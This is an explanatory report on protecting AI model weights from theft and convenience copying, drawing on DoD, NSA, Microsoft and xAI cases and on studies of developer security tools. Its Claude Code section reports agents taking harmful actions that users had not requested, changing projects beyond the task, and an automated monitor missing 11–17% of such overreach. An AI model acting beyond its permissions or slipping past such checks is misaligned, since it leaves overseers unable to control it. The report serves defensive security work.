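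The most useful evidence on causes comes from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018). Auditors visited five of the 104 sites that held technical information about missile defence. A security manager told them that staff encrypted less than 1% of the sensitive but unclassified information they put on removable media. The manager said that some systems were too old to encrypt it, there was no money for encryption software, and the software did not always work with the department's own. Elsewhere, officials said they knew of no requirement to encrypt and no tool for doing so, although a standalone Air Force tool had been available to the whole department since 2013.

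As at the energy company, some staff could not comply and others did not know the rule. Some officials also had no way to record how much classified data staff copied to removable media, so they could not have known whether a ban was working.

The auditors did not choose the five sites at random, so their findings can't show how common these failures are across the department. But they suggest that before an AI company announces a ban, it should check that it can list everyone who is allowed to move data and see what they move.

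### Lawful ways across the gap

**Designated transfer staff** move files for everyone else, after checking that each transfer is allowed. Keeping their number small reduces the risk that one of them is dishonest. If a company is 98% sure of each person, and their honesty is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people would leak is

*1 − 0.98ⁿ*

Nevo applies this calculation to people with full access to the weights. The chance that at least one of them is dishonest is about 64% for 50 people and about 6% for three. If every transfer needs two of the three, at least two would have to be dishonest, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. This added protection depends on the second person actually checking the transfer.

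Having so few people can create a queue. Suppose 40 researchers each request two transfers a day and each transfer takes one agent 15 minutes. That is 20 hours of work, which three agents can finish in an eight-hour day. Two agents can handle only 64 of the 80 requests, leaving 16 over each day. After a five-day week, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than a day. If each transfer needs two agents, the company needs at least five agents to keep up. It could instead reserve the two-person rule for transfers out, since those are the ones that could contain weights.

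**Scanning stations** check a drive for malicious software before anyone connects it to the protected network. A scan might have caught the 2008 program, which had been circulating on the internet for months, but would probably have missed the SolarWinds back door, which arrived inside a genuine update. The scanner also needs regular updates, or it will miss recent threats.

**One-way links**, also called data diodes, are hardware that carries signals in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A link pointing inwards can deliver updates and data to the isolated network, but weights can't leave through it. The receiving side can't send back a confirmation, so the sender may not know that a file arrived damaged.

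Results need a separate route out, which a company can make slow. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-megabyte set of charts takes 80 seconds to send, but a 1-terabyte checkpoint takes about 93 days. That gives the security team time to notice the transfer, if someone is watching the link.

The delays in the table are estimates. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that shared terminals and a two-person rule let the military move data "at the same speed" as before, but he gave no transfer times.

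| Method | Likely delay | How it fails | Sign that staff are avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated transfer staff | Minutes if someone is free, a day or more with a backlog | An agent approves files unread, or steals them | Requests fall while teams keep using new outside files |
| Scanning station | Minutes for a few files, hours for a large dataset | The scanner does not recognise the threat | Drives appear on protected machines with no record of a scan |
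| Inward one-way link | Seconds to hours, plus any review | A harmful file passes through, or a good one arrives damaged | Staff still carry drives for files that the link could deliver |

Blocked attempts can also show where the approved ways to move data are too slow. The software that Takai and Ferguson described reports every attempt to write to a drive, permitted or not. If most unauthorised attempts come from one team on the evenings before its deadlines, the security team should ask what that team needs to move. It should still investigate each attempt, because one made just before a deadline could still be theft.

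### When isolation is worth the friction

States can collect software flaws that nobody has publicly reported, and faster patching can't protect against those. Isolation helps because an attacker on the internet can't directly exploit a flaw in a machine that has no internet connection. Nevo considers machine-learning software especially insecure because it depends on so many other programs. Those programs also need updates, so machine-learning teams have to bring more software onto an isolated network than most teams do.

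Isolation also makes some workarounds difficult, particularly for files as large as model weights. On an ordinary network, a researcher in a hurry can copy a checkpoint to another server with one command. If the isolated machines have no usable ports, she has no quick way to do the same. Manning's documents fitted on CDs, but a terabyte would fill about 1,400 of them. Typing that much from the screen, at one byte per character and five characters a second for eight hours a day, would take about 19,000 years.

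Small secrets are much easier to take out than model weights. A researcher can remember the idea behind a training method or write down a few settings. An air gap therefore protects weights better than it protects research ideas, and a company that mainly fears losing its ideas will get less protection for the same friction.

Isolation also does little against people who are allowed to carry data out. Takai and Ferguson said a major contributor to the 2010 leak was the large amount of information that SIPRNet users could open with little or no access control. An isolated network on which every researcher can read every checkpoint would have the same weakness. Isolation makes most sense for the few machines that hold the most valuable weights, with limits on who can use them.

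### The rising cost of working without online AI tools

The military's users lost a convenient way to move files. Machine-learning researchers on an isolated network would also lose the online AI tools they use to write code, understand errors and search documentation. The better these tools become, the more output researchers lose by working without them.

Suppose 40 researchers work on the isolated machines and an AI tool would save each of them an hour a day. At the earlier figures of $200 an hour and 220 working days, doing without the tool costs about $1.8 million a year. With the $300 million placeholder for the cost of a theft, isolation would have to cut the annual probability of theft by about 0.6 percentage points to cover that. If the tools improve until they save four hours a day, the cost rises to $7 million and the required reduction to 2.3 points. As before, these figures leave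 out harm to the public, which might justify isolation at either cost.

An AI company can partly avoid this problem by running its own model on the isolated network. Few other employers could do that with a leading model. But researchers may prefer other companies' tools, and each tool would need a contract, an offline version and regular updates. A model on the isolated network also can't look up a software change announced that morning.

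Researchers could instead write code on connected computers, with whatever tools they like, and send it to the isolated network for use on the real weights. This works well for code they can test on a small public model, but badly for the fictional researcher. Her model goes wrong in ways that appear only with the real weights, so she needs help most on the machines that have no online tools. The company would also have to review the incoming code, since an AI tool or an attacker could have put something harmful in it.

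If the tools on the isolated network are poor, an engineer might leave the room, type an error message into a chatbot on her phone and come back with the answer. This would not expose the weights, but it could reveal what the company is working on. Security staff would see little sign of it in the logs, because she carries both the question and the answer in her memory. If staff leave the room more often, or a team that uses AI heavily elsewhere asks the approved model few questions, that would be a reason to ask them what the approved model can't do.

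A company that expects to need an isolated network later should try one early with a single team. While the weights are less valuable, the company can temporarily keep the old way of working for tasks the isolated network can't yet support, and add the missing tools in the meantime. If it waits until a theft seems imminent, the security team will probably have to disconnect everyone at once, and researchers will have to find their own workarounds for the missing tools.

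## Preventing copies made for convenience

If a company isolates only its most valuable weights, its researchers still work on connected machines, where they can copy a file or share a link to it in seconds. Some will make copies they shouldn't to make their work easier. A ban on removable media doesn't protect files in cloud storage, and a search for spies may well miss an employee who copies a file only to finish a report at home.

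### The non-malicious insider

A *non-malicious insider* is someone with legitimate access who puts an organisation's information at risk without meaning harm. The term covers an engineer who uses a workaround, such as knowingly copying a checkpoint to a faster machine, and also one who makes a mistake, such as sharing the wrong folder.

*Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) surveyed computer users at work to test a model of why people knowingly break security rules without malicious intent. The results pointed to practical outcomes, including relative advantage, which roughly means whether breaking the rule works better than following it. The energy company's employees gave a similar reason for using unencrypted USB sticks. But a survey of general computer users can't show how often AI researchers copy weights for convenience,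 or how they would judge the risk to such a valuable file.

### A developer who took classified files home

Nghia Pho joined the NSA in 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, a unit that gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, he took top-secret material home from 2010 until March 2015, on paper and in digital form. He had received training on handling such material, had signed many non-disclosure agreements and knew he wasn't allowed to keep it there.

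Pho said he took material home to get promoted. In a letter to the court, partly reproduced in emptywheel's blog post *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), he wrote that he needed extra time at home and material to "cut and paste" so he could write a good performance assessment. He planned to retire in 2019 and wanted to raise his average salary first.

Prosecutors rejected this explanation, arguing that an annual review did not account for five years of taking files home and that some of the material had nothing to do with his work. Both sides may be partly right. An employee who takes files home for each annual review and never returns them will have a large collection after five years, but that doesn't explain the unrelated material. Pho pleaded guilty to keeping the files, not to passing them on, and his lawyer told the court that he had never tried to pass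 them on (Associated Press, 2018).

The fullest official account of the harm is a letter to the judge from the NSA (2018), signed by its director, Michael Rogers. Pho had kept sophisticated intelligence-gathering tools on devices connected to the internet, so the agency could no longer be certain they were secret. It abandoned "certain important initiatives" at great cost and diverted staff from intelligence work to account for everything he had exposed. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that Russian state-sponsored hackers broke into his computer in October 2014 and stole hacking tools, but neither Rogers nor the Justice Department mentioned a theft. Much of the harm would have occurred without one because, as Rogers explained, the government must often treat material as compromised once it loses control of it.

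Prosecutors asked for eight years. In September 2018 the judge sentenced Pho, then 68, to five and a half years in prison and three years of supervised release.

Training, signed promises and the threat of prison did not stop Pho, although one case can't show how many of his colleagues they deterred. The need he gave as his reason was predictable, since the NSA knew its staff had to write performance assessments. AI researchers applying for promotion will similarly want charts of their best results. An employer can set aside time for this work on a secure machine, or give staff a reviewed summary of their work to take home. These measures probably would not have been enough for Pho, who also took home files unrelated to his assessment.

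### A download link that opened a whole storage account

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link to some image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The link led to the company's cloud storage and contained a *token*, a coded signature that gives access to anyone who has the link. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the security company that found the problem, explains that whoever creates such a link chooses what it opens, what visitors may do there and when it expires. This link opened the entire storage account and let visitors read, change or delete files.

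The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including workstation backups of two employees who had since left the company. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. An attacker could also have hidden malicious code in the models that other researchers were downloading. Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

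The researchers had set the link to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, someone changed the expiry date to October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The exposure had lasted almost three years, including more than 20 months after the original expiry date. Microsoft's own scanner had detected the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

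The excessive access looks like a mistake, but someone probably chose the new expiry date for convenience, because a link that lasts 30 years wouldn't need renewing. Microsoft recommends that such links last an hour or less. That suits a program fetching a single file, but a public download page needs a link that keeps working. Wiz's advice to keep a separate storage account for outside sharing fits the task better, because the link could then have stayed open for years without exposing anyone's backups.

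### Keys that AI companies' staff have published

An *API key* is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service under the key owner's account. Developers often keep keys in settings files and can easily publish one with the rest of the code.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had published a key to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to contain data from SpaceX and Tesla. The key let outsiders query the models, which is less serious than letting them download the weights. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to use xAI's reporting programme for outside researchers, and the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub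 within hours. That July, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a US government employee had published a key to more than four dozen xAI models, so a company also relies on outsiders to protect the keys it gives them.

Other leaks may have exposed weights. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in late 2025, searched GitHub for credentials from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies that were on GitHub. One token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or received no reply.

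Wiz and GitGuardian both sell products that find leaked credentials, so they benefit when the problem looks large. The 65% figure covers companies with at least one leak, so a single careless employee is enough for a company to be counted. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of leaking a key, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Wiz also searched deleted copies and employees' personal code, which many scanners miss. This makes the search more thorough, but it also means that some of the leaks would have been hard for an attacker to find.

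The largest figures are even less informative about AI companies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The count covers developers of every kind, and it can also rise because people publish more code or because scanners recognise more types of key. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81%. Anyone who uses those services can leak such a key, so the rise doesn't show that AI companies' own staff have become more careless.

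All these figures measure exposed credentials, not thefts, and they don't separate mistakes from shortcuts. They also leave out copies like Pho's, because nobody can scan employees' homes. The figures are a good reason for an AI company to scan for leaked keys, but they don't show how many convenience copies its staff have made.

### Why the copies accumulate

A copy made for convenience solves a problem immediately, but its risk is hard to see. Microsoft's storage account still looked private to anyone who inspected it, and classified files on a home computer look like any other files. The copy stays after the work is finished because its owner gains nothing by deleting it.

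Leaked credentials can also keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later.

The number of copies at risk depends on how long each one lasts as well as on how often people make them:

*copies in existence = copies made per month × months each copy lasts*

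Suppose 100 researchers each make one copy a month. The company will eventually have 2,400 copies if each lasts two years, but only about 50 if each lasts two weeks. To get down to 50 by persuasion alone, the company would have to stop about 98% of the copying. Deleting old copies automatically is likely to cause much less friction, if owners get a warning and can keep what they still need.

### Comparing the remedies

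A company can also make copying unnecessary, warn people, block them or watch for copies afterwards.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to honest staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data usable only where it is stored | Most large copies, deliberate or accidental | Anything small enough to write down or photograph | Delays whenever the approved environment lacks a tool |
| Links that expire | Access that people forget to remove | Files that someone has already downloaded | Broken links and repeated renewals |
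| Warnings at the moment of copying | Mistakes about what a copy or link exposes | People who know the rule and break it anyway | A few seconds and an interruption each time |
| Blocking | Every attempt by a known route | Routes that the security team has not thought of | Legitimate sharing stops until someone permits it |
| Monitoring | Copies and leaked keys, after the event | Private devices and findings that reviewers dismiss | Little time, but less privacy and some unfair suspicion |

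**Keeping data in place** removes the reason to copy it if staff can do the whole task there. This suits model weights, although small files derived from them can still get out. It would not have helped Microsoft's researchers, who wanted the public to download their models. It would work for the fictional researcher only if her analysis software ran in the approved environment.

**Expiry** works only if people can't set any date they like. Wiz describes another type of link that lasts at most seven days and records who created it. Short limits cause the least trouble when software renews the links. An evaluation that reads a checkpoint for five days would need 120 one-hour links. A program can request them without interrupting anyone, but if a researcher has to, the evaluation will fail on the first night and she will probably copy the checkpoint instead.

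**Warnings** help people who don't know what they are exposing. Microsoft's researchers might well have stopped if they had seen a warning that anyone with the link could delete everything in the account until 2051. Pho, however, already knew the rule. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (Shahriari and Ragan, 2025), which reviews research on everyday computer users, describes an experiment in which dialogs that drew attention to critical information significantly reduced unsafe actions. It also cites evidence that users often overlook important warnings. A company should therefore show warnings rarely. If 100 researchers each share ten files a day, a warning on every file would produce 1,000 warnings a day. If only one link in 200 opens a whole account or leads outside the company, warning about those alone would produce five.

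**Blocking** doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it is easy to leave gaps. Wiz explains that administrators have to disable the kind of link Microsoft's researchers used on each storage account separately. A complete block would also have stopped the researchers from publishing their models this way, and might have pushed them to use a personal account. Blocking is easier to justify for public links to unreleased weights, because honest staff should almost never need one.

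**Monitoring** can catch what the other measures miss, but it helps only if someone acts on the findings. GitGuardian emailed an alert to one xAI employee, and the key kept working for nearly two more months. Alerts should also go to someone on duty who can cancel the key. But cancelling access can disrupt honest work. For example, cancelling the type of link that Microsoft's researchers created requires replacing the storage account's master key, which also disables every other link made with that key. If each project has its own storage account, the security team can act at once without cutting off other projects.

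Detecting a leaked key early and cancelling it quickly can prevent much of the harm, because a cancelled key is useless to whoever finds it later. Neither step helps once someone has downloaded the weights, so for weights it makes more sense to spend first on an environment where researchers don't need their own copies.

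## Placing security checks in developers' work

Microsoft's scanner found the link that exposed its researchers' storage account, but the company dismissed the finding as a false alarm. Software developers see warnings like that all the time. They understand computers far better than most of the office staff and nurses who share passwords, yet they also ignore or switch off many of their employers' security tools. AI researchers spend much of their day writing and running code, so a company that guards model weights will want to build some of its controls into the tools they use for this. How well those controls work depends largely on when and how often they interrupt people.

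### Why developers stop using scanners

*Static analysis* tools read code without running it and flag likely faults, including security flaws. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools and asked most of them to demonstrate one. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 complained that the results did not explain the problem or what to do about it. Seventeen had trouble adjusting a tool to their needs, and 14 disliked how it presented its warnings, which could number in the thousands.

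The timing of warnings also caused problems. A developer who sees a warning while writing the code still remembers what the code is for, but one who sees it weeks later has to work that out again. However, an early warning can break a developer's concentration, so some wanted the tool to run quietly in the background and others wanted results only when they reached a stopping point. One said, "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it," and several disliked leaving their usual editor to read the results.

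Developers still have the same complaints more than a decade after these interviews. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 recent papers and found that over two-thirds mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. Some papers described teams that used a tool less and less until it no longer served any purpose. The review counts how many papers mention a problem, so it doesn't show how much the problem hinders developers.

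Developers have reason to complain about the tools themselves. Wadhams (2024), in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, summarises an earlier evaluation of 46 tools. More than half gave too little detail in their warnings, and more than three-quarters gave poor suggestions for fixing the fault. Many did not let developers permanently dismiss false alarms.

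False alarms can make a more sensitive scanner less useful. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a flaw could occur, and 10 of them contain one. A scanner finds nine of the flaws but also flags 5% of the 990 places without flaws, which adds about 50 false alarms. A developer who gives up after reading 20 warnings in random order will see about three real flaws. Another scanner finds only seven flaws but flags just 1% of the places without flaws, so it produces about 17 warnings in total. The same developer reads all of them and sees all seven flaws.

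*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a survey in which developers at Microsoft said they would accept some missed faults in return for far fewer false alarms. That trade is sensible for ordinary bugs but riskier for faults that could expose model weights, because a single missed fault may be enough for a leak. A company could use a scanner that raises few false alarms for most code and a more sensitive one for the few programs that handle weights. Security staff, instead of researchers, could sort through the more sensitive scanner's results.

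Putting a scanner's findings where developers already work may also help. Wadhams built a process that added the findings to the software a team already used to track its work, and developers said this made them more willing to use the scanner. Their statements are weaker evidence than a rise in the number of flaws they fixed would be.

### When experts struggle with the tool

Some security tools require developers to do more than read warnings. Seccomp, a feature of the Linux operating system, lets a developer restrict which *system calls* a program can make. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. An attacker who takes over a restricted program can do less with it.

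Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers who had used Seccomp before an hour to restrict a program of only 115 lines. Six produced a working restriction. All six restrictions were different, permitting between 9 and 27 system calls, though the researchers had expected them to be much alike. Every developer said they wanted to allow only what the program needed, but they disagreed about what that was.

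Two of the six developers permitted far too many calls. They had recorded every call the program made, including those it needed only while starting up, and allowed them all. An attacker who took over either version could still have started new programs. One of these developers had asked ChatGPT to write the rules, expecting it to be faster, but took longer than anyone else who finished. The other called the result "good enough" but did not feel confident in it.

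Other developers left out stricter rules because a later change to the program might break them. That worry is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a researcher whose experiments change every day. When asked for an ideal design, several participants wanted broad permissions such as "may open files" instead of individual system calls, and some wanted the rules written beside the code they restrict.

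The same researchers tested a less familiar technology in Alhindi and Hallett (2025), *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*. CHERI is a processor design that attaches limits to each *pointer*, a value that gives the location of something in memory. The processor stops a program that tries to reach beyond those limits. Nine developers new to CHERI read 76 pages of guidance, then tried to adapt an 89-line program that produced two warnings.

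All nine participants got rid of one warning, but only six fixed the other. Correcting the code in one place would make that second warning disappear, but the program would still crash because the same mistake remained elsewhere. Several participants then made changes almost at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call *floundering*. One said, "I'm charging around just hoping to change things!" Five had been confident that the warnings would not affect the running program. They understood the theory fairly well, so teaching them more of it might not have helped much.

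The developers also reviewed four proposed changes to other programs. Seven of the nine correctly rejected the faulty change, but the group accepted the three good ones only 13 times out of a possible 27. A second person who approves access to weights could likewise refuse harmless requests because they look unfamiliar.

Both studies are very small, and the participants knew someone was watching them, so the results can't show how often developers make these mistakes. Still, they show that experience and good intentions are not enough to produce consistent rules, even for a tiny program. A company should therefore be wary of asking each researcher to write the limits for her own jobs. The security team could instead write and test a few templates, or set a safe default so that researchers don't have to choose limits.

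### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest body of data on how developers respond to security prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code is an AI program that edits files and runs commands for developers, and in manual mode it asks for permission before many of these actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts. When Claude presented a plan for the work, however, they rejected 39%. Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts, or none:

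- 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts;
- 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer;
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.

Most of those rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete or send files. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

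Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that hospital staff develop to constant warnings. Anthropic also ran the commands past an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, however long the session had lasted.

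| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. But these testers had seen many routine prompts. People who saw only the few actions that a check could not settle might pay more attention, though the experiment did not test that.

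### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most individual and team users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of her work, but she might also trust the agent more after using it safely for months. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between people with short and long sessions.

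Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which of the two to use, so the groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

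An independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, produced a very different result. It asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who decided on each action themselves blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. The task was short and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a developer using Claude Code may see hundreds of safe prompts before a dangerous one.

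Yan's results also show that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted.

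Developers' own accounts are more favorable than the results of Anthropic's experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers found through the researchers' contacts and online communities.

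### What a plan shows that a prompt doesn't

The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates is probably the most useful finding for deciding where to ask for human judgement. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, while the developer is thinking about what she wants, and it describes the aim in words she can compare with her own. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, often with a single line of code.

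That line may not contain enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found 31 in which people had approved prompts that gave too little information. One prompt was for running an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the fullest descriptions usually accompany plans and file edits, while the prompts people see most often show the least.

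But users reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security. A developer may dislike the design or want the agent to start with a different file. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show whether they would spot a dangerous one. A company could find out by placing a harmful step in some test plans, as Anthropic did with its prompts.

A plan also can't cover everything that happens afterwards. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues let an agent use a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which was within its permission but beyond the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the related problem that an action may be impossible to judge on its own. Copying a file to a shared folder might be harmless unless an earlier step made that folder public.

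For model weights, this suggests having a person approve the purpose and limits of the work, and having software check that each action stays within them. The fictional interpretability researcher might ask to compare two named checkpoints in the approved environment until Friday, and to export only charts. Her approver can understand that request, but nobody could sensibly judge each of the thousands of reads that follow. Software can check that each read is from one of the two checkpoints.

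Reviewing plans would also take less time. In the earlier estimate, 40 researchers who debug models faced 40 interruptions a day each, or 1,600 in total. If each researcher submitted two plans a day instead, approvers would have 80 to read. At three minutes per plan, that would take four hours a day, which several people could share.

### Which checks should stop the work

Unlike a warning, a block leaves the developer no choice, so the check behind it has to be accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the automated check, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. Even that rate would mean 20 wrongful blocks a day for a team whose agents take 5,000 such actions daily.

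Those blocks are tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the same task, and it asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When a security check blocks a researcher, the message should likewise name an alternative, such as the approved export service or the person on duty.

According to the same account, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes. Neither that miss rate nor the 11% in the later experiment would be acceptable if such a check were the only protection for a leading model's weights, so a company would still need to limit what any session can reach.

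When a security check runs matters as much as how strict it is. If a researcher's job would write activations to a location she isn't allowed to use, a check at submission can alert her before the job runs. If the only check runs at the end, it may block the result after six hours of computing, and she will be much more tempted to ask a colleague to move the file. The late check should stay, because a program can change its behavior while running, but it should rarely be how she first learns of a problem.

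A reviewer who checks every action may tire and catch fewer dangerous ones than if she checked only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of people. The refusal rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, with two dangerous ones in the first half and two in the second. If the reviewer sees them all, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, she will stop an average of 0.44 dangerous actions. If software sends her only 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and she still catches 17%, she will stop an average of 0.51. That is slightly better, even though one dangerous action never reached her, but both results are so poor that a company shouldn't rely on her alone.

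A company then has to decide which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval. Claude Code lets the agent read files and search text without approval because these actions can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, since developers can review and undo the edits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permission.

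This reasoning fails for model weights, where reading is the main danger. A company can restore a deleted checkpoint from a backup, perhaps losing some work, but it cannot undo a theft. A company that uses a coding agent's default settings could therefore get prompts for harmless edits and none for opening its most valuable file. It should reserve human approval for actions that could move weights out of the protected environment or widen access to them, and leave most of the rest to software.

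### Signs that a check has stopped working

A security check can stay on long after people have stopped paying attention to it. Most signs that people are ignoring a check also have an innocent explanation, so the security team should investigate further before blaming anyone.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve nearly every prompt | Nearly every action was safe | How many people refuse a harmless test prompt that looks dangerous |
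| Allow-rules cover a whole programming language | A team runs many small scripts | Whether rules for named scripts or folders would do |
| Sessions begin with prompts switched off | The work takes place on a disposable machine | What data and networks that machine can reach |
| Staff dismiss scanner warnings in bulk | The scanner keeps repeating a known false alarm | A sample of the dismissed warnings |

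Broad allow-rules need the quickest response because they suppress the prompts most likely to matter. Claude Code's automated mode sets aside rules that would let an agent run any code, but keeps narrow ones. A company could do the same for programs that handle weights, after finding out what the broad rule was for. If it just deletes the rule, the prompts will return and people will probably write another broad rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could hardly control. A broad rule may therefore be the only way they have found to keep working.

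A test prompt gives the clearest evidence, but one round in a small laboratory gives only a rough estimate. If 60 researchers each see a test prompt and eight refuse it, the refusal rate is 13%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Repeating the test every few months would help show whether attention is improving. As with an amnesty for workarounds, the company should tell staff about the tests in advance and promise not to punish anyone who fails one.

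## Introducing controls in research computing

AI researchers write code like software developers, but otherwise they work more like physicists or climate scientists who use supercomputers. They share large machines, leave jobs running overnight and build their careers on results. US nuclear weapons laboratories and supercomputing centres have tightened security for people who work this way.

### What sets scientific computing apart

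Most users of a supercomputing centre work for someone else, so the centre has less power to discipline them than an AI company has over its own staff. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Berkeley Lab in California, had users in all 50 US states and 46 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. If a control gets in the way, a user in another country may borrow a collaborator's account, and the centre may never find out.

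Much of the work also runs unattended. A simulation may wait in a queue for days, run for hours, and pass its results to a script that starts the next one. If a control requires someone to type a code at each stage, the typing takes only seconds, but the work stops until someone is available to do it.

Many users are doctoral students or visitors who leave after a few months or years, so a centre is always teaching newcomers the rules and closing old accounts. Scientists also build their reputations by publishing before their rivals and by sharing data and methods. They can lose credit for a discovery because of a week's delay, while the benefit of better security goes mostly to others.

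An AI company has fewer outside users and publishes less, but its researchers run the same kind of unattended jobs and compete just as hard for results.

### What the Rudman panel found at the weapons laboratories

In 1999, after allegations that China had obtained classified information about US nuclear warheads, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories. A four-member panel led by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites in about three months. The panel concluded that the laboratories had long had little regard for security and were sometimes hostile to it (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

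The panel had evidence of many lapses. One laboratory had given more than 2,000 employees clearance for nuclear weapons data although they didn't need classified information. Some people had clearance for secure areas only because it shortened their walk from the car park. Another laboratory, told to monitor outgoing email, checked the messages but not the attached files. When the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to shut down their computer systems for several weeks to improve security, he met great resistance. After the shutdown, an employee could still copy nuclear secrets onto a tape and walk out with it.

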